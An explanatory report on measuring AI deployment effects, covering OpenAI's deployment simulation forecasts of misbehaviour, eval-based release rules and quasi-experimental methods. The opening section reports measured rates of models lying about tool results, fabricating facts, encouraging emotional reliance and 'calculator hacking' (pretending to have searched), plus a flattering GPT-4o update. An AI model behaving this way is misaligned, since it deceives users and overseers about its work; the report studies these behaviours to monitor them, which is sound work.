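| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
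| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation had no overall advantage. It came closer than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q the observed one. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, and missing by a given factor costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one. The simulation's gain on lying about tools therefore almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts. It did better than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate has hardly moved.

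The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas using the previous rate as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 3. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the search in step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. But Williams and colleagues ran this search in retrospect, and finding one fairly common behaviour is a weak test of the method.

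The forecasts in the table were also made too late to inform the launch. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts beat rates estimated from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmatory, because it corrected an error in the estimated rates after seeing the outcomes. The same test on the forecasts registered before release gave p = 0.13.

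### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate of misbehaviour on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its actual rate. Then

forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. The second compares simulated replies with real ones to the same traffic, so it measures how much the simulated environment differs from the product.

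The errors from changed prompts and from the environment can partly cancel. If the forecast is 6 per 100,000, the rate on the new prompts in the forecast's environment is 10, and the actual rate is 8, then the changed prompts multiply the forecast by 0.6 and the environment multiplies it by 1.25. The forecast is therefore 0.75 of the actual rate. Correcting only the environment error would make the forecast worse, lowering it to 0.6 of the actual rate.

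For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software.

A developer can calculate the full split only after release, because it requires conversations with the new model. Before release, the developer can have the current model answer its own past conversations again and compare the resulting rates with those originally recorded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes this check for GPT-5.4. The rates differed, and OpenAI called its method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The forecasts also cover only the model itself, and OpenAI expects lower rates in the product, where other safeguards block some replies.

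Changes in prompts may be harder to fix than problems with the environment. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also altered its models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked cannot fully explain this variation. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than a longer history.

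Outside auditors usually have only older data. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They could still identify the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems. A coding agent may edit files or call a service that has changed since the original task, and an unreleased model run on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. This second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services. When it had all of these, a model asked to pick the real run from a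 pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. A realistic simulation could still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions in an update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

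### The rarest behaviour a simulation can find

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at exactly that rate occurs once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and 37% of such samples contain no cases. At the same rate, a product that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 500 cases.

A behaviour that nobody is looking for has to be more common to be found than one that people are already checking for. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they set their threshold at 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found nothing new and concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred above the threshold. That conclusion holds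 only if the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases.

Catastrophic failures may be too rare to appear in a simulation. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

### Two models on the same conversations

Deployment simulation keeps the conversation fixed and changes the model that writes the next reply. Like a product test between two versions, it estimates Y(v2) − Y(v1), where Y is whether that reply contains misbehaviour. It cannot show whether people are safer with either model than they would be without a chatbot.

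Holding the conversation fixed also leaves out how users adapt. As with silent running, users' follow-up messages respond to replies that the new model did not write. If the new model is more capable, people may also give it harder or riskier tasks. Williams and colleagues simulate a single reply because simulating several did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. Simulating a longer exchange would still require making up the user's messages.

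The graders label one reply at a time, so they also miss harms that build up slowly. A reply that agrees with the user may be harmless once but harmful if the user gets replies like it every day. This was part of the concern about the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Even the actual rate of 32.1 for encouraging emotional reliance counts replies, not people who became dependent.

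### From good answers to good outcomes

Even with a perfect forecast of the assistant's replies, the support desk would not know whether customers will get their problems solved. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's performance alone can differ from the results people get when using it. The paper reanalyses a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given a complete case description in a single prompt, but people using the models identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without them.

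Raman and colleagues split the 61-point fall in accuracy into three parts. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own messages lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%. Moving from one message to a conversation lowered it further, to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what the benchmark could not measure, mainly that patients rather than models make the final decision.

Deployment simulation would capture much of the first 31 points, because it uses real people's messages and the conversation so far. It would miss the other 30, which depend on what people do with the answer. The division is rough because those 30 points are a remainder, which includes anything the first two steps failed to measure. Raman and colleagues present the figures as an illustration from a single trial and do not expect them to generalise.

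Raman and colleagues also cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers thought notes written with AI help were better, but the AI did not help them direct tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluation that relied on the workers' opinions would have counted the tool as a success. Raman and colleagues recommend using conversation data to test the assumptions it can settle, and running behavioural studies or trials for the most important of the rest.

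### When a score can replace a live test

Running a trial of every product change is expensive, so firms would like to release some changes on offline scores alone. Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that they first need evidence that, among past changes of the same kind, those that raised the score more also raised the outcome more. Medical statisticians call this relationship trial-level surrogacy, and here each past change counts as one trial. Agreement between the scores and human judgements of individual replies is not enough on its own.

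Schultzberg's example is a support assistant. The score is the share of sampled replies that a judge considers correct, and the outcome is the share of tickets solved without a hand-off to a human or another message within seven days. The firm uses a change's gain in score to estimate the chance that it will improve the outcome. It releases the change without a live test if that chance is at least 90%, drops it if the chance is at most 10%, and runs a live test otherwise.

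In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05, and true score gains account for 60% of the variation in true outcome gains. If both kinds of gain follow a normal distribution, the predicted outcome gain for a measured score gain of x points is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. A change that raises the score by 2 points has a predicted outcome gain of 0.19 and a 19% chance of not helping, so the firm should test it live. A change that raises the score by 4 points has only a 4% chance of not helping, so the firm can release it. The cut-offs are a gain of 2.94 points for release and a loss of 3.02 for rejection. Even with this fairly strong link, the firm releases 14% of changes on the score alone, drops 6% and still has to test the other 80%.

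The firm has to estimate the link from past changes, and measurement error makes the link look weaker than it is. In the example, score gains explain 60% of the variation but would appear to explain 24% in the raw data. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling error in both measurements. The correction cannot remove a judge's bias towards one version's style, which can make a real improvement look like a decline. Small samples are also risky. In simulations with a 5% limit on harmful or useless releases, rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeded the limit 20% of the time, compared with 6% for rules estimated from 400.

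Past changes also have to resemble the new one. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of change. Score gains explained 72% of the variation in outcomes for changes modelled on small prompt edits, but only 2% for changes modelled on replacing the model. Pooling the two gave 27%, which is inaccurate for both. Applying the pooled rule to model replacements led to releases of which 10.6% were harmful or useless, against a limit of 5%. This is a serious obstacle to using offline scores to approve a new model. A firm may edit its prompts hundreds of times, but few firms have replaced their model often enough to know how well the score predicts the result.

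Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 headline tests at the news site Upworthy. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction, score gains explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. The rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test. The weak link is unsurprising because the score and the outcome measured different things, but the example shows that the rule can lead to no approvals when the evidence is poor.

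### Auditing releases that skipped the test

Once a firm starts using such a rule, it runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. It never observes outcomes for the changes it releases on the score alone, so it stops collecting the evidence that justified the rule. If developers learn to write changes that get high scores from the judge without helping customers, the firm will release those changes without a live test.

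The remedy is to test a random sample of these releases live anyway. The sample has to be random because a manager who tests only the doubtful releases learns little about the rest. Testing need not delay a release, since the firm can keep a small holdout on the old version.

In Schultzberg's simulation, a firm considers 150 changes in each period, and from the seventh period onwards very large score gains no longer bring better outcomes. Without audits, the firm releases about 19 changes a period on the score alone, and 31% of them are harmful or useless, rather than the promised 10%. A statistical alarm on the ordinary live tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs. If the firm audits 40% of the releases that would have skipped a test, or about eight a period, the same kind of alarm detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three to four periods after it begins. A firm that releases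 fewer changes this way would have to audit a larger share of them to detect the problem in time.

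## Comparing outcomes with their own past

A support desk that gave every agent an AI assistant on the same day can still compare its results with its own history. Researchers call this design an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the outcome before launch, project it forward, and treat the gap between the projected and observed outcomes as the assistant's effect. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) describes the design as arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial is impossible.

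Suppose the desk's resolution rate had risen by one percentage point a month in the year before launch, from 58% to 70%. At that pace, it would have reached 76% six months after launch. It reached only 74%, so the assistant appears to have lowered the rate by 2 points, even though simply comparing the rates at launch and six months later shows a gain of 4.

### Level and trend

The standard model is a single regression. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it using Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places:

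Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Here T is the time in months and T₀ is the month of launch. X is 0 before launch and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before launch, β₂ is the jump at launch, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. The counterfactual is β₀ + β₁T, so the effect in any month after launch is β₂ + β₃(T − T₀).

For the desk, β₀ is 58, β₁ is 1 and T₀ is 12. Very different histories can produce a gap of −2 points after six months, as three examples show.

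| Jump at launch, β₂ | Change in monthly trend, β₃ | Effect after six months | Average effect over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| +1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
| −5 | +0.5 | −2 | −3.25 |

In the last row, agents do badly while they learn the tool but catch up with the old trend after ten months. In the middle row, a small early gain is wearing off. A manager who has only two figures, 70% and 74%, cannot tell these cases apart, but one who has monthly figures can.

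The tutorial originally printed the last term as β₃TXₜ, an error that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) fixed in a *Corrigendum*. The wrong version produces the same fitted line, but β₂ becomes the jump extrapolated back to month 0. An analyst who used it for the last row of the table would read a loss of 11 points at launch instead of 5.

The projection is valid only if the old trend would have continued, and nobody can check that directly. The trend can't continue forever, because at one percentage point a month the desk would be solving every ticket thirty months after launch. Slow changes, such as an ageing customer base, distort the projection little because the trend already includes them. Sudden changes around the launch date are the main problem. For example, a more generous refund policy introduced in the same month would look exactly like an effect of the assistant.

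### How precise the projection is

Projections become less certain the further they extend. If the desk averages the gap over m months after launch and fits the trend to k months before it, the standard error of the average gap is

σ × √(1/m + 1/k + d²/S)

where σ is the typical distance of a monthly figure from the trend line, d is the number of months between the midpoints of the two periods, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the baseline months from their own midpoint.

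Suppose σ is 1 point and the gap averages −2 points over six months. With twelve months of baseline, the standard error is 0.90 and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 0. With 24 months, the standard error is 0.64 and the interval runs from −3.3 to −0.7. The desk can therefore rule out chance only with the second year of baseline.

That calculation treats each month's error as independent of the last. But a staff shortage in March often continues into April, so the errors are correlated (autocorrelation). If errors in neighbouring months correlate at 0.4, the standard error rises by more than a third and the two-year interval widens to about −3.8 to −0.2. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to check the errors left after fitting the model and adjust for any remaining correlation.

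Seasonal patterns cause some of this correlation. If the baseline is long enough to show these patterns, analysts can adjust for them by adding a term for each calendar month, or pairs of sine and cosine curves that repeat every year.

These adjustments barely changed the estimate for the smoking ban but made it less precise. The simple model showed an 11% fall in hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with a 95% interval of 7.5% to 13.6%. When Lopez Bernal and colleagues allowed for season and for the extra variability of the counts, the interval widened to 4.7% to 16.1%. They had 59 months of data, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month, which is more than most firms will have for a new AI product.

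### Launches that take longer than a day

Staff who know that an assistant is coming may change their behaviour before it arrives. If they leave hard tickets open for it, or spend the last weeks in training, the final baseline month looks worse than usual. A 3-point dip in the last of twelve baseline months lowers the projection for the sixth month after launch by about 1.6 points, which would shrink the desk's apparent loss from 2 points to 0.4.

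One remedy is to leave the months around launch out of the model. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted AI coding agents, excludes the month of adoption. The study also shows how monitoring a ratio can mislead. Bug fixes made up a larger share of code changes after adoption, but this seems to be because the total number of changes fell. The interrupted time series models showed no robust rise in defect-related activity.

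When uptake is gradual, a change in trend is more plausible than a jump. For example, agents might use the assistant on 10% of tickets in the first month and 60% in the sixth. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to choose the shape of the effect before looking at the outcomes, so it belongs in the analysis plan. They add that the design works best for outcomes that respond quickly or after a known delay.

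A launch may also change how the desk records its outcomes, for example if the new software closes a ticket after three days without a reply. The resulting jump would appear in the regression as an effect of the assistant. To avoid this, the desk can run the old and new rules side by side for a few weeks, or have reviewers apply the old rule to a sample of new tickets.

### How many papers language models helped to write

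Researchers have used trend projection to study the use of ChatGPT in scientific writing. Scientists could use ChatGPT to write their papers from November 2022, but it was hard to tell who had, because many did not disclose it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) estimated how many used it by adapting a method used to measure pandemic deaths. Demographers compare deaths with the number expected from earlier years, and the paper made the same comparison for word frequencies.

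They used 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Their main analysis covered 26,657 words. For each one, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year, f, and projected the share for 2024 as

expected f₂₀₂₄ = f₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(f₂₀₂₂ − f₂₀₂₁, 0)

The projection of expected word use assumes that a word that was becoming more common keeps rising at its latest pace and that a word that was becoming rarer stays level, which keeps estimates of excess use low. The projection leaves out data from 2023 because language models could already have affected word use that year.

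"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. "Potential", a much more common word, exceeded its projection by 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. This is a lower bound because it misses abstracts that a model edited without adding the word. Combining words raised the bound to 13.6% for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4% for a separate set of ten common words. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two to get 13.5%, which corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year.

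The bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, but these figures may exaggerate the difference in use. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use the models just as often and be better at removing odd words from the output.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound. Let s be the share of papers written with a model's help, h the share of papers that would contain a word if people wrote them all unaided, and m the share of model-assisted papers that contain it. The observed share is then a mixture:

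f = (1 − s)h + s·m

Solving for s gives

s = (f − h)/(m − h) ≥ (f − h)/(1 − h) ≥ f − h

Nobody knows m, but it cannot exceed 1, which gives the middle expression. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projection of 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the tighter bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues use a set of words large enough that almost every paper contains at least one. They then assume m is close to 1 and treat the bound as an estimate of s.

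They fitted the trend to five years of data, 2018 to 2022, and studied about 1.2 million open-access papers.

| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The estimate for 2024 abstracts is more than twice the earlier 13.5%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple gap, which systematically underestimates use, though the two studies also drew on different collections of papers. The higher figures are broadly consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. Researchers can also prompt models for sample text and look for similar text in papers, but two teams that did this for computer-science abstracts in early 2024 got very different estimates, 35% and 18%.

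Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within 2 points. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies directly, so the test covered the algebra and not the projection of those frequencies. The projection is the weaker part, and it becomes less reliable every year. People may pick up words from chatbots in their own writing, or avoid words that now look artificial, and the researchers do not know which effect is larger.

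If people pick up the counted words by themselves, the estimated share of assisted papers can be too high. In the comparison of countries, which uses a fixed set of words, 95% of all papers in 2025 contained at least one of them, and the estimated share of assisted papers was 68%. These figures imply a projection that about 84% of unaided papers would contain one. If the true figure was 90%, the assisted share would be only 50%. The simple gap between the observed and projected percentages would also stop being a lower bound on the assisted share if enough of it came from unaided writing.

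Later studies have extended the approach to other languages. For example, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies it to Korean abstracts from 2018 to 2026. The method estimates how widely people use language models, but finding out whether the papers are any better would require measuring a different outcome.

### When the service fails

An outage removes the system from everyone at once, so researchers can compare users with themselves before and after. It also avoids the selection bias that can arise when people decide when to adopt a tool, as *Beyond Code* (2025) points out. And people cannot opt out of an outage the way some developers opted out of METR's second study.

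Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was about 10% below its average during the outages.

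Several details suggest that the outages caused the fall. They happened at different times on different days, so the market's daily pattern is an unlikely explanation. The team also searched news sources to check that no other service had failed at the same times. Volume dropped about 30 minutes into an outage rather than immediately, which would make sense if investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with news released just before or during the outage, when investors had the most to read.

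The sample is still small, at about sixteen hours in total, and 10% is a large effect for a product less than a year old. A fall during the outage also doesn't show whether investors cancelled their trades or only postponed them.

Later studies cover more outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses OpenAI's incident reports to identify 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports signs that share prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. As rival chatbots spread, however, a ChatGPT outage increasingly measures only the loss of one product, since users can switch to another. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (summarised in LeCompte, 2026, *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*).

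A firm can use outages of its own assistant in the same way, but it needs many cases. The support desk handles about 400 tickets a working day, so the resolution rate for a one-day outage has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and only a fall of about 4.5 points would be distinguishable from chance. With eight such days, the smallest detectable fall would be about 1.6 points.

### Why an outage does not measure adoption

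Even a precise outage estimate answers a narrower question than whether the firm was right to adopt the tool. Write Y(outage) for the outcome when people who normally use the system suddenly lose it. Then

Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(1) − Y(outage)] + [Y(outage) − Y(0)]

The left side is the effect of having adopted the system. An outage measures only the first bracket, which is short-run dependence. The second bracket is the difference between losing the system for a day and never having had it.

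Suppose the desk solves 74% of tickets with the assistant and 70% during an outage, but would have solved 76% if it had never adopted the assistant. Judging by the outage, the assistant would seem to add 4 points, but adopting it lowered the rate by 2. The outage rate could be 6 points below 76% because agents are out of practice and nobody has updated the template replies since launch.

The second bracket can also be positive. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that access to an AI assistant raised the issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, during outages, agents who had used the system still outperformed those who never had. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. Measuring the benefit of adoption by what these agents lose in an outage would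 understate it, because they keep part of the benefit.

The length of the interruption also matters, because people can put off a task for an hour but not for a month, and over several days they may find a way around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) concludes that Italian users did so after the country's ChatGPT ban.

Instead of waiting for a failure, a firm can withdraw the assistant on a few randomly chosen days and check whether the resolution rate returns to its old path. If it does, a coincidental change at launch becomes a less likely explanation for the original shift. If it doesn't, the assistant may have had no effect or a lasting one. Asking people which tasks they found harder or put off on those days can help distinguish the two. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), for example, uses diaries to study how knowledge workers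 coped without language models.

### Fake launch dates and unaffected outcomes

An analyst can test a projection by pretending that the launch happened earlier. The desk might fit a trend to the first twelve months of its baseline and project the next six. Nobody had the assistant then, so any gap between the projection and the actual results must have another cause. Two years of baseline allow seven such tests, each starting a month after the last. If their gaps range from −3 to +3 points, a gap of −2 after the real launch is not unusual. The tests share most of their data, so seven good results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be. A desk that wants to repeat the real comparison every month also needs the alarm limits for continuous data, which a later section covers.

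Kobak and colleagues ran their word analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than 1 percentage point, so ordinary changes in fashion are unlikely to explain the 5.2-point gap for "potential". The pandemic years produced large gaps too, with up to 190 excess words in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. The method evidently detects any abrupt change in writing, whatever the cause, so it cannot identify the cause by itself.

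The kinds of excess words helped distinguish the pandemic's effect on vocabulary from the change in 2024. Kobak and colleagues sorted the words into content words, such as "remdesivir", and style words, such as "notably", without seeing which year each came from. The pandemic's excess words were nearly all content words, while those of 2024 were nearly all style words. Editing by a language model would produce the 2024 pattern, but a new research topic would not.

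The desk can make a similar comparison by tracking an outcome that the assistant could not affect, such as the resolution rate for telephone calls if the assistant only drafts written replies. Suppose that calls fall 1.5 points short of their projected resolution rate and written tickets fall 2 points short of theirs. Most of the apparent harm then probably has a shared cause, such as a faulty product. The check fails if the assistant affects calls indirectly, for instance by giving agents more time for them.

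### Reporting several trends

When analysts can't tell from the data which trend is right, they should show the result under each plausible one. For the desk, each of the four assumptions about the months after launch gives a different result.

| Assumption about the rate without the assistant | Projected rate | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at its launch level | 70% | +4 |
| It rises by half a point a month | 73% | +1 |
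| The unsolved share keeps shrinking by the same proportion | 74.6% | −0.6 |
| It rises by one point a month | 76% | −2 |

The third row assumes a proportional decline, because the last unsolved tickets are usually the hardest. The unsolved share fell from 42% to 30% in the year before launch, and another six months of decline at the same proportional rate would bring it to 25.4%. This curve and the straight line differ by at most about half a point during the baseline year, so monthly figures that scatter by a full point cannot show which is right. Six months after launch, the two projections differ by 1.4 points.

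*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) estimates how much generative AI raised grades in the courses most susceptible to its use, but COVID had disrupted grades shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The estimate is 0.010 grade points (standard error 0.045) if the pandemic's effect on grades was entirely temporary, and 0.071 (standard error 0.024) if that effect was permanent. Only the second estimate would be evidence that AI raised grades. The study reports both as the ends of a range.

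## Comparing adopters with later adopters, non-adopters and outside benchmarks

A manager who can't tell which trend to project can look for a similar group that did not get the system. Suppose the firm runs a second support desk with similar tickets and no assistant. Its resolution rate also rose by one point a month in the year before launch, from 58% to 70%. Six months after launch, its rate was 72%, while the rate at the desk with the assistant was 74%.

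Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

(74 − 70) − (72 − 70) = +2

Projecting the first desk's own trend gave an estimated effect of −2 points. Both desks were on course for 76%, but the desk without the assistant fell 4 points short, perhaps because a new product confused customers. If the same thing slowed the first desk, projecting its trend wrongly attributes those 4 points to the assistant, which turns +2 into −2.

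### What parallel trends requires

The estimate of +2 depends on an assumption called parallel trends: without the assistant, both desks would have changed by the same amount. In terms of potential outcomes,

estimate = effect on adopters + [adopters' change in Y(0) − comparison group's change in Y(0)]

Parallel trends means that the bracket is zero. The desks may start at different levels, because the subtraction removes any constant difference. But nobody can check the assumption after launch, because the first desk's Y(0) is then missing. A year of equal growth before launch makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

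The manager should therefore find out why the second desk slowed. If it slowed because it lost its best trainer, the first desk would not have shared the slowdown, and −2 is the better estimate. If the desks shared only half of the slowdown, the first desk would have reached 74% without the assistant, and the assistant had no effect.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale. Suppose the second desk had gone from 50% to 52%. In percentage points, the same change would take the first desk from 70% to 72%, which gives an effect of +2 points. In proportional terms, the second desk rose by 4%, and the same rise would take the first desk to 72.8%, which gives an effect of +1.2 points. The desk should choose the scale in its analysis plan.

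Comparing only two desks also gives a less precise estimate than the number of tickets suggests. Each rate is based on 8,000 tickets over four weeks, so the estimate has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from 0 to 4 points. That interval doesn't account for anything that affects a whole desk at once, such as a good supervisor leaving. Measuring how much such events matter requires several desks in each group.

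Self-selection can violate the parallel-trends assumption even when the two groups look alike. For example, a desk that usually solves 70% of its tickets might have a bad month at 67% and buy the assistant in response. If it returns to 70% by itself while other desks stay level, the calculation will attribute the 3-point gain to the assistant.

Interference can bias this comparison, as it can a half-and-half trial, because the first desk's use of AI can change the second desk's results. The estimate is too large if the second desk receives the first desk's hard tickets, and too small if it copies the first desk's good replies.

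### When groups adopt at different dates

A release in waves gives the analyst a series of comparisons. Economists long analysed such rollouts with a single pooled regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ

Here α is a constant for each desk, γ is a constant for each period, and D is 1 once a desk has the assistant. β measures the effect correctly if the effect is the same for every desk from the first day, but it can have the wrong sign if the effect grows over time.

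In a hypothetical example, two desks would both have stayed at 70% without the assistant. The assistant adds 1 point in its first quarter at a desk and 5 points in its second.

| Desk | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, launches in quarter 2 | 70% | 71% | 75% |
| Late, launches in quarter 3 | 70% | 70% | 71% |

The assistant helps in every quarter in which a desk has it, by 2.3 points on average, but the pooled regression gives β = −1. This estimate averages two comparisons. Between the first and second quarters, the early desk gains 1 point and the late desk gains nothing, which gives +1. Between the second and third, the late desk gains 1 point and the early desk gains 4, which gives −3. The second comparison is misleading because the early desk already has the assistant, so its growing benefit is subtracted from the late desk's gain.

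The repair is to compare each wave only with desks that are still waiting. For a wave that launches in period g, the effect in period t is

effect(g, t) = (Y of the wave in t − Y of the wave in g − 1) − (Y of waiting desks in t − Y of waiting desks in g − 1)

The analyst calculates this for each wave and period, then averages the results with weights chosen in advance. In the example, the method gives the correct +1 for the early desk in quarter 2 but no estimate for quarter 3, when no desk is still waiting for the assistant. A third desk that stays at 70% without the assistant would let the analyst recover the other two effects.

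The best-known study of a staggered AI rollout is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents who didn't yet or never would. Productivity rose 15% on average, but the gains varied widely. Less skilled agents gained 30%, and agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

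Managers chose which agents got the tool first and favoured productive ones. Subtracting each agent's own past performance removes that initial difference, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the chosen agents had been improving faster than the others before launch. The result would still be too high if managers had picked people who were about to improve. Interference probably makes the result too low, since agents without the tool could learn from colleagues who had it.

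Agents who followed the suggestions more closely also gained more, but this is weaker evidence because agents choose whether to follow a suggestion. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a more recent field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where the lowest-rated agents followed the suggestions most often. Simply comparing heavy and light users there would mix the effect of use with the difference between weak and strong agents.

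The 15% is now a historical figure because the assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and left human agents in charge of every conversation. The study covers one firm and has no data on wages or the firm's later hiring.

### Building a comparison from several sites

Sometimes no single site resembles the one that launched. Wilder and Zhou match the design to the number of comparable units: a projected trend when there are none, difference-in-differences when there is one, and synthetic control when there are many. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of sites without the system:

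counterfactual in month t = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the mix and the launching site before launch, then keeps them fixed afterwards. Suppose the firm has three other sites:

| Site | Weight | Four quarters before launch | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 76 |
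| B | 0.4 | 62.5, 62.5, 62.5, 62.5 | 66 |
| C | 0 | 80, 80, 81, 81 | 82 |
| Weighted mix | 1 | 61, 64, 67, 70 | 72 |
| Desk with the assistant | | 61, 64, 67, 70 | 74 |

Together, A and B match the desk's figures for the year exactly, although neither has the right trend on its own. The estimated effect is 74 − 72, or +2.

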